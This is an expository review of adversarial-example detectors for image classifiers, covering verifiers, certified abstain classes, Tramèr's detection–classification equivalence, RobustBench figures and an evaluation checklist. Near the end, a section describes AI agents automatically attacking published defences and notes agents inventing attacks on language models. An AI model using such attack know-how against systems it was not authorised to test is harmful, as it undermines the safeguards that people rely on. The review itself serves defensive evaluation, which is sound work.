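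Both tests allowed perturbations of up to 8/255 and a false positive rate of 5%. Doubling the attack's steps and adding ten restarts lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, so the new figures are probably close to the true ones. In Yin and colleagues' test, an adversarially trained network had scored about 47% without any detector. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the defence falls short because the detector for the correct class never learns to keep its score high when someone alters an image of that class. Training all the detectors on altered versions of every image might help.

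### The signature-guided verifier

*Learning to Verify*, a November 2026 paper by Vashagh and Razavi-Far, also leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network, the verifier, to check its labels. They divide the training images into four parts:

- 20% for finding "signatures", the patterns of internal activity typical of each class,
- 50% for training the verifier,
- 15% for choosing the best version of it,
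- 15% for setting the rejection thresholds.

The classifier trains on the first two parts together, and the official test images are kept for the final evaluation.

To find the signature of a class, such as "cat", the method compares the classifier's late-layer activations on real cats with those on other images altered so that the classifier labels them "cat". It keeps up to 256 activations that best separate the two groups, and records the typical value and spread of each for real cats.

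The verifier begins as a copy of the classifier. For each training image x with correct label y, PGD looks for an altered image u that minimises

CE(f(u), r) − CE(g(u), y) + 0.05 · G(u, r).

CE is the cross-entropy loss, f the classifier, g the verifier and r a chosen wrong label. The first term pushes the classifier towards r, and the second pushes the verifier away from the correct label. G is small when the image's activations match the signature of class r and are closer to it than to any other. The attack takes seven steps within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

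The verifier then learns to give these altered images their original labels. It also trains on clean images, where an extra loss term keeps its output probabilities close to the classifier's. The verifier is therefore itself an adversarially trained classifier.

In use, the system needs no signatures. It computes

A(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the classifier's label)

and rejects the image if A(x) reaches the threshold for that label. Each threshold is the value that 5% of clean calibration images with the same label exceed.

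The tests used three datasets and three training runs. Each attack targeted both networks and produced 1,000 images that the classifier mislabelled as a chosen class. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Another test took examples from AutoAttack and refined them against the verifier. The C&W attack had an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, and the others had an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The table gives the share of adversarial images detected at a 5% false positive rate.

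| Attack | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 80 steps | 38.8% | 41.7% | 46.9% |
| APGD, 80 steps | 38.6% | 42.1% | 47.0% |
| AutoAttack, then 80 steps of PGD | 39.0% | 43.0% | 46.9% |
| C&W, ℓ2 | 2.7% | 2.4% | 62.0% |

The verifier did far better than the four simpler detectors in the same study, all of which were almost always evaded by informed attacks. But it offered almost no protection against the ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. It did much better on STL-10, perhaps because the images are 96 × 96 pixels instead of 32 × 32. An ℓ2 budget of 3.0 allows a typical change of about 5 levels per value on STL-10, compared with 14 on CIFAR-10, because it is spread over more values.

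The signatures seem to contribute little to detection. Without them, the AUROC under PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 79.1% to 83.2%, although the verifier became less accurate on clean images. Detection depended much more on training on attacks, and the AUROC fell from 81.7% to 1.0% in a version that left this training out.

The evaluation assigned each altered image only one wrong label in advance, but an attacker who doesn't mind which wrong label results could try all nine, as Tramèr and colleagues did. The three ℓ∞ attacks all finish by optimising against the verifier in a similar way, so their close agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unrelated attacks would be. The three did not include selective or orthogonal descent.

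The study also doesn't compare the verifier with an adversarially trained classifier used alone. With the thresholds set on calibration images, 57% of the PGD examples on CIFAR-10 got past the verifier. Since the classifier was correct on about 93% of clean images, this implies a robust accuracy of roughly 40% with detection, below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017 without a detector. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ. The verifier does let the defender keep the ordinary classifier, which labels clean images more accurately than an adversarially trained one.

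### Certified detection

A stronger attack can lower any of these figures. In *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) avoid this by computing bounds that cover every input within the budget. They add an "abstain" class to the classifier and train it so that, for as many images as possible, every permitted change leads to the correct label or to "abstain".

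Their method extends interval bound propagation, which starts with the range of values each pixel can take, from x − ε to x + ε, and computes a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. For a layer with weights W and biases b, input ranges with midpoints c and half-widths r give output ranges with midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative endpoint with zero.

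These ranges always contain the true values but can be much too wide. Suppose two units output the same pixel value and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but the method treats the two units as independent and gives a range from −2ε to 2ε. This excess width grows with depth, so the network has to learn weights that keep the bounds tight.

An image with correct label y passes if, for every wrong class k and every permitted input,

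max( z_y − z_k , z_abstain − z_k ) ≥ 0,

where the z's are raw scores. The network may classify some altered versions of an image correctly and abstain on others. The training loss reflects this by using the smaller of two losses, one for the correct label and one for "abstain".

The table gives results on CIFAR-10. The figures without an abstain class come from *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018).

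| Method and ℓ∞ budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No abstain class, 8/255 | 49.5% | 32.0% |
| Abstain class, 8/255 | 44.4% | 36.4% |
| Abstain class, 16/255 | 33.6% | 32.1% |

At 8/255, the abstain class raises certified accuracy by about four points and lowers clean accuracy by five. The two columns need to be read together because a network that always abstains would meet the condition above for every image. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) makes the same point about certified detectors for patch attacks, in which the attacker replaces part of an image.

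*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) uses several abstain classes, because one may not cover all the altered images. At first, most adversarial examples ended up in a few of these classes, and ten classes worked worse than one. A penalty for unused classes solved this. On CIFAR-10, the paper reports certified accuracy more than five points higher than with a single abstain class. Its comparison for a deep network at 8/255 is harder to interpret. It lists PGD success rates of 60.3% for the new method and 63.6% for the old one, but 63.6% is identical to the certified error that Sheikholeslami and colleagues had published.

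*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer approach that needs no special training and uses a limit on how fast a network's scores can change. Suppose changing the input by an ℓ2 length of d can move the difference between any two raw scores by at most B · d. If the network labels a clean image "cat", the score for "dog" is no higher than the score for "cat". An attacker with budget ε who changes the label to "dog" can therefore give "dog" a lead over "cat" of at most Bε. A detector that rejects every input whose top score leads the second-highest by Bε or less catches every successful attack within the budget.

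This works well only if B is small. Some networks have a small B by design, and on one of these, the detector provably detected every attack within the budget. For ordinary networks, the provable bounds are too large to be useful, so Zhang and colleagues estimate B near each input by comparing the input with a slightly altered copy. The guarantee does not hold wherever the estimate is too low. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the detectors rejected all the adversarial examples in the tests, and the guarantee covered 62% to 82% of them.

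With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, however, one version of the detector also rejected 93.6% of clean images, so catching every attack meant little. Adversarially training the classifier reduced the false positive rate to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. On a vision transformer, the detector caught every attack with 3.6% false positives, but the budget was only 0.1. By comparison, changing every value of a 224 × 224 colour photograph by one level (1/255) gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.5.

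### Costs and evidence

Asymmetrical training requires the most attack computation. With ten classes there are ten detectors, and each image falls outside the class of nine of them. Attacking the image once for each of those nine, with 40 steps per attack, takes 360 gradient steps, compared with seven in Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training. Yin and colleagues call the amount of computation a major drawback, and on ImageNet they tested only one detector, for dogs. The verifier also uses seven steps per image, though each step involves two networks. Interval bounds require no attack and only about two passes through the network per image, but Baharlouei and colleagues trained for 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10.

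The table compares the cost on clean CIFAR-10 images with the most demanding published result for each method.

| Method | Cost on clean images | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic adversary training | false positives not given separately | over 70% detection accuracy, ℓ∞ 1/255 |
| Repeated retraining on raw scores | 5% rejected | 2.9% of attacks caught, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
| Asymmetrical training, generative | 5% rejected | 37% robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
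| Signature-guided verifier | 5% rejected | 38.6% of attacks caught, ℓ∞ 8/255; 2.7%, ℓ2 3.0 |
| One abstain class | 55.6% error | 36.4% certified, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
| Score-change limit, with adversarial training | 32.2% rejected | at least 99% of attacks caught, ℓ2 0.5 |

At 8/255, none of the hardened detectors clearly beats plain adversarial training, which fits the proof in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) that detecting and classifying adversarial examples are closely related tasks. Among the uncertified methods, the generative detectors have the best evidence, because an outside group attacked them and checked that more steps and restarts changed the results little. The abstain class reaches almost the same figure, guaranteed against any ℓ∞ attack within the budget, but its network mislabels or rejects more than half of clean images.

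## Checking whether a claimed defence is credible

Most tests of hardened detectors let the detector reject 5% of clean images. Whether that is acceptable depends on how rare attacks are.

### False alarms and the threshold

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are adversarial, and its detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. The detector flags 95 of the adversarial inputs and 49,995 of the 999,900 legitimate ones, so the system turns away about 526 legitimate inputs for every attack it stops.

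For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about one in 10,500. Confirming a rate that low takes a lot of clean data. A detector with that rate would raise about one false alarm on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. Even a detector that raised none could have a false positive rate of about 0.03% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), or 300 false alarms per million clean inputs.

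The attacker controls what share of the inputs is adversarial, so that share can change. If 10% of a million inputs were adversarial, a detector with a 95% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate would raise 95,000 correct alarms and 45,000 false ones. A designer therefore can't pick one threshold that suits every use, and should report the true positive rate at several false positive rates, including very low ones.

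Many papers instead report only the AUROC (or AUC), which averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. For example, two detectors could both have an AUROC of 95%. Detector A scores 90% of adversarial images higher than any clean image, but cannot tell the other 10% from clean ones. Detector B scores every adversarial image higher than 95% of clean images, but lower than the other 5%.

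| False positive rate | Detector A catches | Detector B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90.1% | 0% |
| 5% | 90.5% | 100% |

B is the better detector if the system can reject 5% of clean images, but it is useless if the limit is 1%. The AUROC doesn't reflect this difference.

### One measure for the whole system

True and false positive rates leave out how often the classifier itself is right. Robust accuracy with detection covers both parts of the system. It is the share of images that meet two conditions:

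- the system accepts the clean image and labels it correctly,
- it rejects or correctly labels every altered version within the budget.

A system that rejects everything scores 0% on this measure, because rejecting a clean image counts as an error. For a system that never rejects anything, the measure equals ordinary robust accuracy, so detectors and plain classifiers can be compared directly.

Few papers on detectors report this figure, but a reader can often work out a lower bound:

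robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false positive rate + false negative rate + clean error).

The false negative rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector misses. The bound holds because the defence can fail on an image in only three ways: the classifier mislabels the clean version, the detector rejects the clean version, or the detector misses an altered version that the classifier mislabels. Adding the three rates may count some images more than once, so the true share of failures is at most the sum.

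In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Florian Tramèr applies this bound to several detectors, including one for CIFAR-10 that Raghuram and colleagues published in 2021. The classifier's clean error was 5%, and the detector missed at most 19% of adversarial images and flagged at most 20% of clean ones. These figures add up to 44%, so the claimed robust accuracy with detection is at least 56%. If the three kinds of failure overlapped as much as possible, the robust accuracy would be 80%.

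The calculation depends on the attack used to measure the false negative rate, and a weak attack makes the detector look better than it is. An AUROC alone gives no useful bound, because it doesn't determine the false positive and false negative rates at any threshold.

### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

Rejecting an altered image seems much easier than working out its correct label. Tramèr proved that, if running time doesn't matter, the advantage is no more than a factor of two in the budget:

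*If a system has robust accuracy with detection R at budget ε, one can build from it a classifier that never rejects, has robust accuracy of at least R at budget ε/2, and is at least as accurate on clean images.*

Given an input x′, the new classifier

1. runs the original system and returns its label if it accepts x′,
2. otherwise searches all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that the system accepts, and returns the label of that input,
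3. guesses at random if there is no such input.

To see why this works, take an image x with correct label y that meets both conditions in the definition above. The attacker moves it by at most ε/2 and submits the result, x′. If the system accepts x′, it gives the label y, because x′ is within ε of x. If the system rejects x′, the search will find an accepted input, since x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2 of x′. The search may return a different accepted input, but that input is also within ε/2 of x′ and therefore within ε of x, so the system must label it y. Every image that counts as a success for the original system at ε thus counts as one for the new classifier at ε/2.

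Suppose a system labels a single pixel "dark" at values up to 0.35 and "light" from 0.52, and rejects everything in between. A dark pixel at 0.30 is safe at a budget of 0.2, because the attacker can't push it beyond 0.50. With half that budget, the attacker can submit 0.40, which the system rejects. The new classifier then searches within 0.1 of that value, from 0.30 to 0.50. All the accepted values in that range are dark, so it outputs "dark". If the attacker could move the pixel by 0.15, to 0.45, the search would run from 0.35 to 0.55 and might return 0.53, which is light.

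The theorem also has a converse. A classifier with robust accuracy R at ε/2 can be turned into a system whose robust accuracy with detection is at least R at ε. The new system labels x′ with the classifier, then searches within ε/2 of x′ for any input that the classifier labels differently. If it finds one, it rejects x′.

Suppose the classifier correctly labels every input within ε/2 of x. The new system then accepts x, because the search finds no other label within that distance. If it also accepted an altered version x′, within ε of x, with a wrong label, the classifier would have to give that wrong label to every input within ε/2 of x′. But the point halfway between x and x′ is within ε/2 of both, and the classifier can't give it two labels.

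Unlike the first construction, this one lowers clean accuracy, because the system rejects any clean image that lies too close to a class boundary. A classifier with 94% clean accuracy and 75% robust accuracy could become a system that labels only 75% of clean images correctly.

### The parallel with error-correcting codes

The factor of two also appears in coding theory. If a sender transmits each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one. The only valid messages are 000 and 111, so flipping one or two bits always produces an invalid message. To correct the error, the receiver can pick the nearest valid message, which turns 001 back into 000. But if two bits of 000 flip and 011 arrives, the nearest valid message is 111, which is wrong.

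In the theorem, clean images correspond to valid messages and the attacker's change to the flipped bits. The new classifier corrects errors by looking for a nearby valid message.

### What the theorem leaves open

The search makes the new classifier impractical. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If each may move by up to 4 levels either way, it has 9 possible values, which gives more than 10^2,900 images to check. Gradient descent on the detector's score might find an accepted input quickly, and for an image that the original system handles, any accepted input within range would have the right label. But gradient descent isn't guaranteed to find one. Tramèr considers an efficient version of the construction implausible, at least with this approach.

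Because of this, the theorem doesn't rule out problems in which a detector is easy to compute and a robust classifier is not. It does extend results about classifiers to detectors when those results hold regardless of running time. If no classifier can achieve both high clean accuracy and robustness at ε on some task, no detector can achieve both at 2ε.

The theorem also requires a distance for which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. All the usual norms satisfy this, but patch attacks do not. Two small patches in opposite corners have little area, but the smallest single patch that contains both covers the whole image. The converse also requires a point halfway between two images, which doesn't always exist under ℓ0. If two images differ in three pixels, any image between them differs from one of the two in at least two pixels.

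### What fourteen detectors implied

The theorem gives readers a way to check a new detector before anyone attacks it. They compute its claimed robust accuracy with detection, then compare it with the robust accuracy of the best known classifier at half the perturbation budget. If the detector's figure is much higher, either its designers have unknowingly made a breakthrough in robust classification or their test was too weak.

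Tramèr did this for 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the claim implied a more robust classifier than any then known. One of the clearest cases is a CIFAR-10 detector by Miller and colleagues (2019). Its results imply a robust accuracy with detection of 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, a typical change of about 13 levels per colour value. The theorem then implies that a classifier exists with 75% robust accuracy at half that budget, 1.45, where the best classifier known at the time had 30%.

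The table gives a selection. The claims are lower bounds.

| Detector | Data and budget | Claimed accuracy with detection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (LID) | MNIST, ℓ2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Yin and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 1.7 | 90% | 66% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
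| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Lee and colleagues (Mahalanobis) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Roth and colleagues (odds-based test) | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel (PCA and others) | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |

The odds-based test is one of the two exceptions. Its claim at 8/255 was lower than what classifiers already achieved at 4/255, so the check gave no reason to doubt it. But the attack by Tramèr and colleagues had cut the test's detection rate to zero at the same budget. The check can expose implausible claims, but a false claim can still pass it.

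Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether a classifier with unlimited running time could be that good, but points to evidence that robust classifiers lack data rather than computation. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on its training images, but this does not generalise to new ones. The slow classifier in the theorem uses no training data beyond what the detector had, and uses its extra computation only when it labels an input.

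A fairer objection is that Tramèr may read too much into what the 14 papers claimed. Most of them tested a few fixed attacks, none designed to evade the detector, and Tramèr treats the results as estimates for the worst case. If the designers meant only that they could detect those particular attacks, the theorem implies nothing about their results, but the results also don't show how well the detectors would work against an informed attacker.

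Certified systems can't overstate their robustness in this way, and their results come close to the factor of two. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in Tramèr's comparison guaranteed 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255. The certified system with an abstain class guarantees 36.4% and 32.1% at twice those budgets, 8/255 and 16/255. This suggests that, with present methods, the option to abstain about doubles the budget at which a system can guarantee similar robustness. The theorem doesn't require this agreement, since anyone with unlimited time could certify a classifier exactly by trying every allowed change.

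### The best classifiers today

The comparison needs an up-to-date figure for the best classifier, which is available from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists AutoAttack's four parts: two versions of PGD that tune their own step size, one of them targeted; FAB, which looks for the nearest class boundary; and Square, which uses no gradients. AutoAttack's settings are fixed, so different groups get comparable results.

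*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the leaderboard's networks with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust network in three categories as of July 2026.

| Data and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary network, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.60% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

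The first figure is about 30 percentage points above the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017. The newest network on the leaderboard is from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere.

All three records belong to *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which adds a sparsifying step to networks that have already been adversarially trained. It measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each internal channel on the training images. Before each activation function, it replaces any value a with μ if |a − μ| ≤ ασ, and leaves larger deviations unchanged. The idea is that small deviations from the mean carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them. Amini and colleagues choose α by searching for the value that gives the most robustness without hurting clean accuracy.

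The step raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet. These gains call for some caution because the step has zero slope near the mean, which may hide gradients from AutoAttack. Amini and colleagues also ran their own adaptive attack, but no independent group appears to have published one. The figures without the step are the safer reference. The CIFAR-10 figure is also close to the 74% that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* with adversarial training on 300 million generated images.

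One can use these figures to redo Tramèr's comparison for the Mahalanobis detector. The detector's claimed 81% at 20/255 implies a classifier with 81% accuracy at 10/255. The best network on RobustBench has 75.28% at 8/255, and its accuracy can't be higher at 10/255. The claim therefore still exceeds the best known classifier, eight years after the detector's publication. The same is true of Hendrycks and Gimpel's detectors on ImageNet. Their claimed 76% at 10/255 implies a classifier with 76% at 5/255, but the best network has 62.12% at 4/255.

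Some old claims no longer stand out. The results claimed for Ma and Liu's (2019) ImageNet detector implied a classifier with 68% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1/255, when the best classifier had 55%. Today's best network must score between 62.12% and 78.80% at that budget, so it may well have reached 68%.

Robust accuracy also seems to have a ceiling. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on generated datasets of varying size and quality, and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90% at a budget of 8/255, however much computation goes into training. From a small study, they estimated that people also classify at most about 90% of images correctly after AutoAttack has altered them to fool the best network, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer look like their original class. A detector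 that scores well over 90% at 16/255 would imply a classifier that beats this human estimate at 8/255, so such a result should prompt a closer look at the attack used to test it.

The leaderboard also sets a minimum for new detectors, because a classifier that never rejects anything already has a robust accuracy with detection of about 75% at 8/255. A detector that scores lower gives less protection, although it may label clean images more accurately. The signature-guided verifier scores roughly 40%, so its claim is believable but not impressive.

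### Automated retesting

Plausibility checks don't replace attacks, and expert attackers are scarce. Carlini and colleagues built the benchmark AutoAdvExBench to test whether AI agents can attack defences instead. Each agent receives 1,000 images and a budget, and may write and run any code. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy under attack falls below half its clean accuracy. This standard is lenient towards the defence, since one whose accuracy drops from 90% to 50% does not count as broken.

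The agents first get the defence to run, then make it differentiable, try FGSM, and extend the attack to many steps. In the benchmark's first version, the agent that did best on published defences completed these four stages for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 implementations, so most failures came before any attack began. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. A defence may therefore survive such a test because its code is old, even if it isn't robust.

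In the conference version of July 2025, the strongest single model broke 30% of the published defences, and the agents combined broke 37%. There seem to be no results for today's much stronger models. In related work from 2026, *Claudini* describes agents that invented attacks on language models more effective than over 30 existing methods. An inexpensive automated attack is therefore a reasonable first test for any new defence. If the attack succeeds, and someone confirms that the agent attacked a faithful copy of the defence, then the defence is broken. The confirmation is needed because Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings. A failed attack is very weak evidence that a defence works.

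### A checklist for front ends and detectors

The order matters, because each step relies on the ones before it.

1. **Fix the threat model.** State the norm, the budget, what the attacker knows, and whether any wrong label counts as a success. For a defence with random steps, also state how many tries the attacker gets. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a later attack refutes the claim.

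2. **Choose a baseline.** Compare the system with the best adversarially trained classifier at the same budget, and report the accuracy of both on clean images. Then remove the front end or detector and test the classifier alone. This would have shown, for instance, that a convolutional network gained nothing from PCA. For a detector, also halve the budget and apply Tramèr's check.

3. **Attack the finished defence adaptively.** In their 2019 guide to evaluation, Carlini and colleagues call this the most important part of any paper on a defence, and consider tests with non-adaptive attacks to be "of very limited utility". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* adds that the attack should come after the design is final. If the designers change the defence in response, they need a new attack, much as a model tuned on its test data needs new test data. AutoAttack is a useful start,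 but RobustBench itself invites adaptive attacks to supplement it, since designers may adapt their defences to a fixed set of attacks.

4. **Use many restarts and several attacks, and count the worst result for each image.** Suppose that one attack defeats images 1 to 4 out of ten and another defeats images 4 to 7. Each leaves an accuracy of 60%, but an attacker who can use both leaves only 30%. Keep adding steps and restarts until the accuracy stops falling. Ten restarts were far too few for the sparse coding front end.

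5. **Raise the budget until the defence has to fail.** *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) expects an accuracy of 0% once the attacker can turn every image grey, and anything higher points to gradient masking. A detector may rightly reject a grey image, so it needs a different version of this test, in which the budget is large enough to replace the image with a clean one from another class. Raghuram and colleagues' detector shows why this matters. On MNIST, its claimed robust accuracy with detection was at least 74% at an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could often just submit the other digit.

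6. **Report false positives and robust accuracy with detection.** Set the threshold on one set of clean images and measure the false positive rate on another, preferably from a different source as well. Give the results for several thresholds and state how many clean images the test used. For a front end, the equivalent cost is the drop in clean accuracy.

7. **Move beyond MNIST.** The wavelet front end did much worse on CIFAR-10 than on digits, even at a far smaller budget. CIFAR-10 may be too easy as well. On CIFAR-100, which has the same format but 100 classes, the best robust accuracy in Bunzel's comparison is 44.78% at 8/255, about 30 points lower than on CIFAR-10.

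8. **Release code that runs, along with the trained networks.** For AutoAdvExBench, Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers on defences with public code and could get the code of only 46 to work within a few hours each. Outdated libraries and missing instructions caused most of the failures. Attackers outside the original group can retest a defence properly only if they can run the same system that its designers tested.
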